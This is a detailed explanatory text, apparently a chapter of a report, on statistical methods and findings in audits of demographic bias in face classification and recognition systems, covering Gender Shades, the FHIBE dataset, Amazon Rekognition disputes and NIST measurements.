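IBM's classifier mislabeled 34.7% of about 271 darker-skinned women, which gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, so it runs from about 29% to 40%. If auditors drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

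The interval shows which comparisons the data can support. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women, 34.7%, is not meaningfully different from Face++'s 34.5%, since a single error more or less would change either figure by 0.4 points. But the gap between IBM's rate for darker-skinned women and its 0.3% for lighter-skinned men is far too large to be an accident of sampling.

The formula fails when there are no errors, because it gives a standard error of zero. IBM mislabeled none of the 27 lighter-skinned South African women, so an auditor can instead calculate how high the true error rate, *p*, could be before a perfect result became implausible. The chance of no errors is (1 − *p*)^27, which falls to 5% when *p* is 10.5%. A common shortcut, 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of people, gives 11%. The true rate for lighter-skinned women could therefore be as high as about 11%. That is still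 well below 26%, the lower end of the interval for darker-skinned South African women, so the evidence for a gap is strong, although its size is uncertain.

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many people. To measure IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women to within one percentage point, an auditor would need about 8,700 of them. This calculation covers only sampling error. It assumes a random sample, but the members of six parliaments are not one, and it does not account for wrong labels.

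### Small groups, many comparisons and repeated photos

Each trait an auditor adds divides the same photos into smaller groups. FHIBE, the test set that Xiang and colleagues built, has 10,318 photos. Sorting them by age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 intersectional groups with a median of 9 photos each. If a system made no errors on nine different people, its true error rate for their group could still be as high as 28%.

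Results for very small groups can be misleading. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tested face detectors on distorted photos. In one dataset, the error score was 8.9% for feminine-presenting people, 9.6% for masculine-presenting people and 4.9% for people who chose a gender outside the binary. The last group contained only two people, so its lower score is weak evidence that the detectors work better for that group.

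Merging small groups makes the estimates more precise but can hide the gap an intersectional audit is meant to find. Keeping them separate can produce more false alarms, because the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of groups. Twenty groups form 190 pairs. If the software worked equally well for all the groups, testing every pair at the usual 5% false-alarm rate would still flag nine or ten pairs on average.

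Schumann and colleagues compared the skin-tone ratings of five expert photographers in India with those of five in the United States. They tested 36 photos separately, two of each of 18 people, and found statistically significant differences for three. Chance alone could produce about two. The researchers treated the result as suggestive and then found regional differences in a much larger test of trained annotators.

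One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons. With 190 pairs, the limit for each would be about 0.026%. Xiang and colleagues used this correction and compared only groups with at least ten people. With such a strict limit, an audit will miss some real gaps, especially in small groups. Choosing a few comparisons in advance, as Gender Shades did with its four groups, allows a less strict limit, so the audit can miss fewer gaps. When an auditor picks out the worst of many groups afterward, that group's measured error rate also tends to be too high, because chance has usually raised it.

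Several photos of one person are worth less than the same number of photos of different people. If software fails on someone's face once, it is more likely to fail on that face again. With *m* photos of each person, the effective sample size is approximately

number of photos ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* measures how similar the results are for photos of the same person, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For 600 photos of 100 people, with *r* at 0.5, the effective size is about 171. An auditor who treated all 600 as independent would report an interval only about half as wide as it should be. One solution is to calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling people instead of photos.

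Having photos of the same person in both the training and test data also inflates accuracy, because the software can learn to recognize the person or the background instead of the skin. Matias and colleagues suggest that this explains reports of 99% accuracy in classifying skin tone, a task on which human raters often disagree. They therefore kept each person's photos in only one of the two sets. Near-duplicate images cause a similar problem, and *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* kept only 11,394 of Fitzpatrick17k's 16,577 images after removing them.

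### Test sets built with consent

Many benchmarks consist of web photos of people who never agreed to take part and never described their own gender or ancestry. A few research groups have instead recruited participants and asked them for this information. An early example, the first version of Casual Conversations, includes 3,011 people, all recorded in North America and mostly facing the camera.

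Sony AI released a more varied photo set, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), in 2025. Data-collection companies recruited people to submit photos of themselves and report their age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Participants received a median of 12 times the local minimum wage and can withdraw their photos later without returning the money. The final set covers 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas.

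Xiang and colleagues collected 28,703 photos and kept 10,318. They rejected 6,868 for poor quality or failure to meet the specifications, and 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms. They removed another 3,848 because the person who submitted the photo might not have been the person in it. Higher pay for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, may have encouraged this kind of fraud. The photos cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal work and the data platform added about $450,000. The total is roughly $74 per photo kept, not counting the time of the 25 staff members who worked on the project.

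Self-reporting leaves some labeling problems. Sony accepted participants' reported ages and pronouns because it had no way to verify them, according to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). FHIBE still sorts skin into six Fitzpatrick categories. It records pronouns instead of gender identity, partly to protect participants' privacy, so auditors can't use it to calculate a separate error rate for transgender people. Recruitment excluded residents of mainland China and four US states, including California and Texas, and participants had to pass an English test. About 45% of the photos come from Africa and 4% from Europe, and older people are underrepresented.

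Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test models on eight tasks, including face detection and verification. The groups with the worst results more often included people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry, but the pattern varied between models. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on people with type II skin and African ancestry who used the pronoun "he", while another detector, MTCNN, did best on people with the same skin type and ancestry who used "she".

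The choice of test set can reverse a result. Models that detect people in images were more accurate for darker-skinned people on FHIBE but more accurate for lighter-skinned people on FACET, another benchmark. FHIBE's detailed labels helped explain the conflict. One detector's accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible, and Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference by skin tone among photos that showed most of the body. With only skin-tone labels, auditors could have attributed the whole gap to skin tone.

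FHIBE is small compared with the 951,766 photos in NIST's 2015 test of gender classifiers, and its license forbids using it to train ordinary AI models. Its photos are less varied than those on the web, with people usually near the camera and in the center of the frame. Models performed better on FHIBE than on test sets taken from the web for many tasks, so error rates measured on it may be lower than those on everyday photos.

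## Repeat audits and the companies' responses

Gender Shades tested three companies' gender classifiers in the spring of 2017. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the same companies' services again to find out whether a public audit leads companies to fix their products. Their paper, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), also tested two companies that were not in the first audit: Amazon and Kairos, a small, privately held face recognition firm.

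### Disclosure before publication

Buolamwini and Gebru shared their results with the companies before publishing, much as security researchers commonly report a flaw to a program's maker privately and allow time for a repair. On December 19, 2017, they sent their paper, with the company names removed, to Microsoft, IBM and Face++. A New York Times article made the names public on February 9, 2018, and the paper followed at a conference on February 24.

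Several earlier audits had kept the companies anonymous or examined only one company. Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming several competitors puts more pressure on each of them, because a company that does nothing can fall behind a rival that reacts. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. Buolamwini showed IBM's updated results at the conference.

### The retest of August 2018

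On August 21, 2018, the auditors tested all five services on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. They left out any face that a service failed to detect and counted the label with the higher confidence as the service's answer. Some of the 2018 error rates below come from subtracting the published reductions and gaps.

| Service | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
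|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | – | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | – | 31.4% | 0.0% |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 percentage points at IBM, 19.3 at Microsoft and 30.4 at Face++. Overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies narrowed the gap without reducing overall accuracy.

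All five services still did worst on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's remaining gap comes from only about four mislabeled faces. If four errors fell at random among the benchmark's darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, all four would fall on the women about 3% of the time. The gaps for IBM and Amazon are much more certain, because IBM mislabeled about 46 darker-skinned women and Amazon about 85.

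Buolamwini (2019) told a congressional committee in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* that even gaps of a few points affect many people when a service processes millions of faces. At its 2018 error rate, Microsoft's service would mislabel about 15,000 of a million darker-skinned women.

The retest also helps show whether poor photographs caused the errors, which the results from the South African portraits had only partly resolved. Microsoft's new classifier labeled nearly all the darker-skinned women correctly from the same photos used in the first audit. Poor lighting may have made the task harder for the old version, but the photos contained enough information for accurate classification.

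### Did naming the companies cause the improvement?

The timing and the companies' own statements suggest that Gender Shades prompted the improvements. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, and accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had singled out. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had error rates for this group in 2018 that were still within the range of the three audited companies' rates in 2017.

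But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017. Their error rates may have been falling just as fast from a higher starting point, and Raji and Buolamwini accept that they cannot compare rates of improvement. The two companies were not a random sample either, since the auditors chose Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to police and Kairos because it had publicly discussed Gender Shades. Kairos knew about the problem and still mislabeled more than a fifth of darker-skinned women, so awareness alone was not enough to fix it within six months.

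Publicity also does not easily explain the improvement at Face++. The company appeared to be the least responsive of the three named, yet its error rate fell the most. The auditors looked only at English-language posts and American media, so they could have missed statements in Chinese. On this evidence, the audit probably prompted or hastened the updates at IBM and Microsoft, but the size of its effect is unknown.

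The companies may also have improved their results on this test more than their classifiers in general. The auditors did not give them the benchmark, but the Gender Shades paper contained enough information to rebuild it, so a company could have tuned its classifier to the test, deliberately or not. IBM tested its new classifier on a replica and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence above 99%.

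*Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) tested gender classifiers on faces from the Global South. Microsoft's service was 10 percentage points less accurate for women than for men, and Face++'s was 38.5 points less accurate. On the parliamentary portraits in August 2018, the largest gap between any two groups for Face++ had been 3.6 points. The difference could be due to tuning the software to those portraits, but it could also be due to harder photos or changes to the software after 2018. In any of these cases, the 2018 score is a poor guide to how Face++ performs elsewhere.

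The companies mostly credited their improvement to broader training data, but they did not publish enough detail for outsiders to confirm this. To reduce bias, IBM also built a new dataset, Diversity in Faces, from Flickr photos, without giving the people who had uploaded them a chance to consent to their use in face recognition.

### The ACLU's test of face recognition

Amazon's Rekognition service offers both face recognition and gender classification, and the ACLU tested its face recognition a month before the re-audit. Snow (2018) describes the test, which cost $12.33, in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The ACLU built a gallery of 25,000 arrest photos and searched it for every member of the House and Senate. At the default threshold of 80%, Rekognition matched 28 of the 535 members to photos of other people.

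The software compared about 13.4 million pairs of faces and made 28 false matches, or roughly one in 480,000 comparisons. Even at that rate, it wrongly matched one in 19 members of Congress.

People of color made up about 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches, or about 11 of the 28. The software falsely matched roughly 10% of the members of color and 4% of the others. If every member had been equally likely to be falsely matched, 11 or more of the 28 would have been people of color only about 1.5% of the time. The disparity is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the software may not be its only cause. If the arrest photos included a disproportionate number of people of color, members of color would have had more similar-looking strangers to be matched with.

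Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong threshold. On July 26, 2018, a spokesperson said that 80% was acceptable for pictures of "hot dogs, chairs, animals" but that Amazon guided police to use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). The next day, Matt Wood, a general manager at Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommended 99% instead. The ACLU (2018) pointed out that Amazon's June 2017 instructions for the same kind of search of arrest photos, written with the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, set the threshold at 85%.

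Amazon also repeated the test with a larger set of photos and its recommended threshold of 99%, and reported no false matches. This is plausible at a higher threshold, but the test searched for people who were not supposed to be in the gallery, so it could not measure false negatives. A police force deciding whether to use the 99% threshold would need to know how many real suspects the software would miss.

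At least one customer did not follow the recommendation. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reported that the Washington County sheriff's office had told Gizmodo it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. The ACLU's test was closer to that office's practice than Amazon's rerun was.

### Amazon's objections to the re-audit

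Wood responded to the re-audit in January 2019, the day after its publication, in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He objected that Raji and Buolamwini had tested gender classification and presented the results as evidence about face recognition, which uses different technology and training data. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation made the same complaint about press coverage in *Note to Press* (2019).

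As with the similar objection from NIST's researchers, the distinction is fair but does not change the main finding that Amazon was selling a gender classifier with a very large performance gap.

Wood's objection about confidence is harder to assess. He wrote that the auditors had not disclosed their threshold and that results were much better at the recommended level. The auditors had accepted the more probable label for every face, however low the confidence. A customer using a 99% cutoff would discard the uncertain labels, and the error rate among the rest would usually fall, as it did in IBM's own test. But the people whose labels are discarded get no usable answer, and they may belong disproportionately to one group.

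*Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) compared gender labels for people with and without Down syndrome. Amazon's service was about 7 percentage points less accurate for people with Down syndrome, and Clarifai's was about 4 points less accurate. Among labels with a confidence of at least 99%, the gaps grew to 24 and 15 points, so a stricter cutoff does not necessarily make a classifier fairer.

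Wood also said that the auditors had used an outdated version of Rekognition, which Amazon had improved in November 2018. The version was outdated by the time the paper came out, but customers were using it when the auditors tested it in August. Amazon had since run its own test on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

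A gap of 31 points would have been obvious in samples of that size. The update may have removed most of it, or Amazon's photos may have been easier to classify than the parliamentary portraits. Sorting people by ethnicity instead of skin type could also have hidden some of the gap. Wood gave no error rates for each group, so outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

In a second test, Amazon compared photos from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and found no false matches at the 99% threshold. The test measured face recognition, so its result does not refute the finding about gender classification. Wood also did not report how many correct matches the threshold excluded. NIST could not run its usual tests on Rekognition because, according to Wood, the software could not be downloaded and run outside AWS.

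The two sides even disagreed about whether they had been in contact. Wood wrote that the researchers had not acknowledged Amazon's offers to discuss the results. Buolamwini emailed Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, in the summer of 2018, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019).

In March 2019, 26 researchers published a rebuttal of Amazon's response and asked the company to stop selling Rekognition to police. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition* reported that the number of signatures later reached about 45.

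Wood had defended the product partly by saying that Amazon had received no reports of police misuse in more than two years. According to Packt's *Over 30 AI experts join shareholders in calling on Amazon to stop*, the signatories called this argument unfair and cited research showing that police operators often do not know a tool's settings or how to interpret its results. Operators who do not know that a threshold exists are unlikely to report setting it too low.

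### Which companies still sell gender classification

IBM shut down its service in 2020, when it left the face recognition market. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire the gender label from its Face service, and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. Google removed gender labels from its Vision AI service because it considered appearance a poor basis for inferring gender. These decisions went further than the 2018 updates, which made the labels more accurate but kept them on sale.

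Amazon and Face++ kept their gender classifiers. Amazon is closing two other Rekognition features, streaming video events and batch image moderation, but AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Image* states that the rest of the service remains available.

In its developer documentation, AWS now describes the gender label as a prediction based on physical appearance and tells customers not to use it to determine gender identity. It gives the example of a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings, whom the software might label female. AWS considers the label best suited to aggregate statistics, such as the percentage of women among a social media platform's users, and advises against using it for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services.

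This advice addresses some objections to gender classifiers, but it does not remove the effect of a performance gap. If a classifier labels many darker-skinned women male, a platform's statistics will undercount women unless the classifier also labels about as many men female. The undercount will be largest where most users have darker skin.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The 2018 gap persists in some open-source classifiers. It is unclear whether it persists in commercial services, because none of the recent studies described here retested one on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women separately. The August 2018 scores for Amazon and Face++ are more than eight years old, and IBM and Microsoft no longer offer a product to test.

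The clearest recent evidence comes from *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (January 2026), which ran three open-source classifiers on images of people created by two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Two of the classifiers were least accurate for Black women. InsightFace labeled 39.5% of Black women correctly in images from the older version and 58.5% in images from the newer one, while DeepFace labeled 32.5% and 58.5% correctly. The third classifier, FairFace, was at least 95.5% accurate for women of every racial group.

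The image generator may have caused some of these errors by drawing a man when asked for a woman, but this is unlikely to be the main reason, since FairFace recognized nearly all the same pictures as women. FairFace's results also show that a gap this large is avoidable. Features other than skin color mattered too. InsightFace correctly labeled 76.2% of the women prompted to look "intelligent", but only 32.8% of those prompted to look "unintelligent".

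Companies can now also label photos with a general AI model instead of buying a dedicated classifier. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, April 2026) tested four models that accept images, sound and text. The table shows their error rates on 120 images of women and 120 of men from the first version of Casual Conversations.

| Model | Women mislabeled | Men mislabeled |
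|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni (Alibaba) | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal (Microsoft) | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3n (Google) | 0.8% | 1.7% |

Three of the four models made more errors on women. Their error rates for women are considerably lower than those of the three commercial classifiers in 2017, which mislabeled about 11% to 21% of all the women in the parliamentary portraits, although the photos are different. The gaps between women and men are also uncertain. Gemini's gap is seven errors against one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The four models are older or smaller than the best now available. The results also group all women together, so the error rate for darker-skinned women could still be higher.

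A model's accuracy can also drop sharply on a different set of images. Phi-4 labeled 95.4% of the people in the first version of Casual Conversations correctly, but only 48.8% in the second version, which covers seven countries. The other three models were at least 94.4% accurate on both versions.

The Down syndrome study, published in February 2025, is the most recent of these tests to include Amazon's classifier. Amazon's service mislabeled none of the women with Down syndrome but labeled some of the men female. These errors ran in the opposite direction from those in Gender Shades, and an audit limited to skin type and gender would not have detected them.

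Popular face datasets are also poorly suited to checking whether the original gap has closed. Matias and colleagues used software to estimate the skin tones in several of them, including FairFace's dataset and others built for fairness testing. None had a substantial share of people in the five darkest steps of the ten-step Monk scale. A classifier could therefore score well on any of these datasets and still often misclassify darker-skinned women, the group with the highest error rates in 2018.

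## Face recognition and age estimation: the NIST measurements

The auditors of gender classifiers used photos they could collect themselves and services they could reach over the internet. Companies send their algorithms to NIST, which runs them on millions of photos from US government files. NIST does not release the photos, so developers can't tune their software to the test set, as they could have done with the parliamentary portraits. Having so many photos also lets NIST make the many millions of comparisons needed to measure an error that occurs a few times in a million.

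Participation is free and voluntary. Companies had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the verification test by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The algorithms are prototypes and may differ from the products the companies sell. NIST sees only their inputs and outputs, so it can measure a performance gap but can't trace it to the training data.

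### The 2019 study

For their 2019 study, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, portraits of applicants for immigration benefits, visa application photos, and photos of travelers entering the United States. Most images of the first three types met official portrait standards, but the border photos did not because officers have little time and no control over the surroundings.

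Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photos, the researchers used country of birth as a stand-in for race and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. This excluded countries such as France and the United States, whose native-born populations have ancestors from several continents. The groups are still coarse. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (updated December 2025) notes that the test's Nigerian group includes Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many other peoples.

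To measure false positives, the researchers compared 442,019 immigration portraits with 441,517 portraits of other people, a total of 195 billion comparisons for each verification algorithm. They then sorted the pairs by how much the two people had in common demographically. Earlier tests had often paired strangers at random, so many comparisons were between people as different as a young woman and an old man. Software rarely confuses such people, and an impostor would not choose the passport of someone so different. In a Department of Homeland Security study that Grother and colleagues cite, pairing people of the same age, sex and race raised the false positive rate about a hundredfold. NIST's current tables use only pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

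### False negatives: small gaps that depend on the photo

The choice of algorithm affected false negatives more than the demographic group did. Some algorithms missed fewer than 0.5% of true matches and others more than 10%, while the rates for different groups usually differed by less than a factor of 3.

Which group had the most false negatives also depended on the type of photo. In mugshots, Asian and American Indian people had the highest false negative rates and Black people the lowest. In the border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates than others, especially older people. Women and younger people often had more false negatives, but there were so many exceptions that Grother and colleagues declined to generalize. In the good-quality immigration portraits, false negatives were so rare that the researchers could hardly measure a gap between groups.

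This pattern suggests that photography is one cause. NIST gives the examples of a camera that underexposes dark skin and one that isn't adjusted for very tall or very short people. Aging may be another explanation for the mugshot result, since some groups may have had more time between their two photos.

A group with a low false negative rate can also have a high false positive rate. If an algorithm gives higher scores to every comparison within a group, more true matches and more false ones reach the threshold. Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology, whose work Grother and colleagues cite, found that African Americans had fewer false negatives and more false positives than white people in mugshots. NIST uses the same trade-off to explain gaps in identification, where most of the gaps found in verification also appear.

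### False positives: large gaps even in good photos

In the 2019 study's verification tests, false positive rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Rates for people from some countries were 100 times those for people from others. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and the oldest adults and youngest children had more than middle-aged people. In mugshots of Americans, rates were highest for American Indians and also elevated for African Americans and Asian Americans.

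Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. This suggests that the makeup of the training data matters, though it is one of several possible causes. Poor photography can't be the main explanation, because the gaps appear in high-quality portraits.

The large gaps have lasted. The Federation of American Scientists analyzed NIST's verification results from March 2025 and calculated averages for the ten best-performing algorithms:

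| Groups compared | Ratio of false positive rates |
|---|---|
| People born in West Africa and in Eastern Europe | about 23 |
| Women and men | about 4.6 |
| People over 65 and people aged 20 to 35 | about 2.9 |

NIST's description of its table refers to East Africa, but the Federation refers to West Africa, so the exact region is less certain than the size of the gap.

The gaps are wider between groups defined by several traits at once. The top-performing algorithm wrongly matched about one pair in 50 among West African women over 65, compared with one in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The Federation puts the ratio at 358 but warns that narrow groups have fewer photos and that dividing one uncertain rate by another increases the uncertainty. The 23-fold average is therefore a better summary than the extreme case.

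Results from 2026 are similar. In June, Grother presented an algorithm's false positive rates for men aged 20 to 35. The algorithm came from Innovatrics, a Slovak company. The rate was about one in 24,000 for pairs of men born in Poland and one in 1,550 for pairs born in West Africa, a 15-fold difference. Both rates exceeded the algorithm's nominal rate of one in 33,000, which probably understates the risk because a test on mixed pairs includes many people who look nothing alike. When the two men in a pair were born in regions far apart, the false positive rate was often around one in a million or lower.

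Singal reported in September 2026 that different companies had taken the lead in NIST's verification tests but the demographic gaps remained (*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

### Do newer versions have smaller gaps?

Between 2020 and 2025, the false negative rate of the best verification algorithm in one NIST test fell by two-thirds, to 0.13%. The Federation of American Scientists checked whether the false positive gaps had also narrowed. It started with the 20 best algorithms, which came from 12 companies, and kept the eight companies that had submitted at least four versions. For each company, it calculated whether the three ratios in the table above had tended to rise or fall over time.

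All three ratios fell at Toshiba, Idemia and ROC (formerly Rank One Computing). They rose at SenseTime, a Chinese company. The other four companies had mixed results. Absolute gaps may still have shrunk where the ratios grew.

The Federation concludes that companies can reduce bias but does not consider the evidence definitive, and this caution is justified. If each ratio were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, about one company in eight would show a fall in all three by chance. Three companies did, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. The analysis also measured how consistently the ratios moved, not how far, so a steady trend may be small.

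Companies have also had a stronger reason to work on other errors. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that developers entered NIST's tests mainly to reduce false negatives overall. Grother's team planned to report accuracy in a way that would push developers to equalize false positive rates across demographic groups, and NIST's current tables rank algorithms by the ratios between those rates.

### How a gallery multiplies a small error

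A small gap in false positive rates for a single comparison can become large in a search, as the earlier example of a 10,000-person gallery showed. If each comparison has a false positive rate of *f* and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of *N* people is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

The next table applies this to two groups, one with a rate of one in a million per comparison and the other with 23 times that rate, the average gap from March 2025.

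| People in the gallery | Rate of 1 in a million | Rate of 23 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 20.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 90.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | almost 100% |

With 1,000 people in the gallery, few searches in either group produce a false match. With 100,000, a search for an absent person from the second group nearly always produces one, while nine in ten such searches in the first group still correctly find nobody. With a million, the gap narrows only because the system has become unreliable for both groups. An operator could raise the threshold to reduce false matches, but the system would then miss more true ones.

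Usually only part of the gallery is likely to produce a false match, because most false matches occur between people who resemble each other. Suppose 30,000 of the 100,000 people in a gallery belong to the second group and false matches happen only within that group. The chance of a false match is then about 50% instead of 90%. A group that makes up a larger share of the gallery will have more false matches even if the algorithm is equally accurate for every group.

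NIST deliberately included this imbalance in its identification test because real galleries have it too. The gallery contains border photos of 349,746 people, and NIST searches it with 858,098 better photos, some of people in the gallery and some of people who are not. NIST cites false positive rates about 200 times as high for East Asian women, and about 19 times as high for West African women, as for Eastern European women. In another of its examples, the rates were no more than three times as high.

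The gallery groups contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and these differences affect how the ratios should be interpreted. If false matches occurred only within groups and remained fairly rare, the larger number of East Asian women would account for a factor of 3.4, leaving a roughly 60-fold gap per comparison. Under the same assumptions, the 19-fold ratio for West African women understates the gap per comparison, which would be about 50-fold, because they had fewer potential matches than Eastern European women.

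### Identification algorithms that escape the pattern

Some identification algorithms do not behave like a series of separate comparisons. In the 2019 study, Grother and colleagues detected no false positive gap in identification algorithms from a few developers, including Idemia. They also listed algorithms from NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks as having stable false positive rates. These rates hardly changed as the gallery grew, which is inconsistent with the formula.

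A verification algorithm has only two photos, so it can't determine whether a similarity score of 80 is unusual for people who look like those pictured. An identification algorithm can compare the probe image with everyone in the gallery. If the probe resembles hundreds of people, the algorithm can require a higher score from the best candidate before declaring a match.

One possible method is to adjust each score by the scores of the runners-up. Suppose the closest strangers typically score about 60 for a person in group A and about 70 for a person in group B. A candidate who scores 75 stands out by 15 points in group A but by only 5 in group B. A single threshold for the adjusted scores would treat these candidates differently, even though their original scores were the same. The adjustment also compensates for a larger gallery, where the closest strangers score higher.

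Lowering the score of a false match in a crowded group can lower the score of a true match too, so a tester would have to check that the group's false negatives did not increase. The adjustment also depends on who is in the gallery. NIST warns that its measured identification rates do not apply to other galleries, so a buyer would need to repeat the test with the gallery it intends to use.

### Are the best algorithms fair?

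Defenders of face recognition argue that the best algorithms have tiny or undetectable gaps. The identification results support them, since NEC's algorithm was also, on many measures, the most accurate that NIST had tested by 2019. Error rates have continued to fall. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best algorithm in a 2025 test searched a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots, missed 0.05% of the people who were in it, and gave a false match for 0.3% of those who were not.

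Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice false positive rates differ between racial groups by a factor of about 1.5. That figure could be compatible with NIST's much larger ratios if the company compares groups who live in one country and were photographed with similar cameras. But Klare gave the figure in conversation and the Federation published no data behind it, so outsiders can't check it.

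In verification, the algorithm with the best overall performance in March 2025 still had a false positive rate about 17 times as high for people born in West Africa as for those born in Eastern Europe. NIST's list puts the algorithms with the fewest false negatives first, so an algorithm can rank near the top despite a large gap in false positives. A buyer who wants a small gap has to check the results for the particular algorithm and task.

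Companies can also choose a favorable comparison. In 2022, Corsight AI announced equal false positive rates for men and women in the Black and white test groups, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. In the same round of NIST results, the false positive rate for its worst-served group was 20.63 times the geometric mean of all groups. The geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of *n* rates, so a single very high rate affects it less than it would affect an ordinary average. Across all the algorithms, the ratio of the worst-served group's rate to the geometric mean ranged from about 6 to more than 300 for false positives, but was almost always between 1 and 2 for false negatives.

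Even honest measures can rank two algorithms differently. In this invented example, each algorithm has four groups:

| Algorithm | False positives per 100,000 comparisons | Worst rate ÷ best rate | Worst rate ÷ geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Q | 2, 2, 2, 12 | 6 | 3.8 |

Q looks fairer by the first measure and P by the second. P works unusually well for one group, and Q unusually badly for one. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports that the testing company Fime and academic partners similarly concluded from their research that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias.

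Critics reply that low error rates on good photos are a poor guide to accuracy in harder uses. In March 2026, the best algorithm for comparing mugshots missed about one true match in 500, but it missed about one in 30 when comparing kiosk photos with visa photos. False positives can also increase. Grother showed that two different people could receive a high similarity score when one image measured only 32 by 24 pixels, and that both kinds of error became more common as a face turned away from the camera. The Federation cites some evidence that demographic gaps grow as the task gets harder. The 2019 study used no surveillance video or web photos, so it can't show how large the gaps are in a typical criminal investigation.

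More accurate software can produce more errors in total. If a new version makes a tenth as many mistakes per search, but customers run 20 times as many searches because it is more accurate, the number of mistakes doubles. If the ratio of error rates between groups stays the same, the extra mistakes will fall mostly on the same groups as before.

One possible objection to NIST's numbers is that some of the data may be mislabeled. If one person appears in the files under two names, the algorithm will correctly match the photos, but NIST will count the match as a false positive. The Federation suggests that such errors may be more common in some countries than in others.

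Suppose a tester compares 10,000 photos of West African men with 10,000 others, and 100 people appear in both sets under different names. At the rate Grother reported, one in 1,550, the 100 million comparisons would produce about 64,500 false matches. The wrong labels would account for 100 of them, or less than 0.2%, so they can't explain a 15-fold gap in verification.

In identification, however, searching for each of those 100 people would cause a false alarm. That is 1% of 10,000 searches, more than three times the 0.3% rate of the best mugshot algorithm. Wrong labels could therefore create or exaggerate a gap in identification, especially for algorithms that make few real errors. Twins have a similar effect, although matching one twin to the other is a real error.

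### Age estimation by group

NIST also tests software that estimates a person's age from a photo. Shops and websites use such software to check whether customers meet a minimum age. Age estimation is a form of face analysis rather than face recognition. The usual measure of its accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which the estimates are too high or too low.

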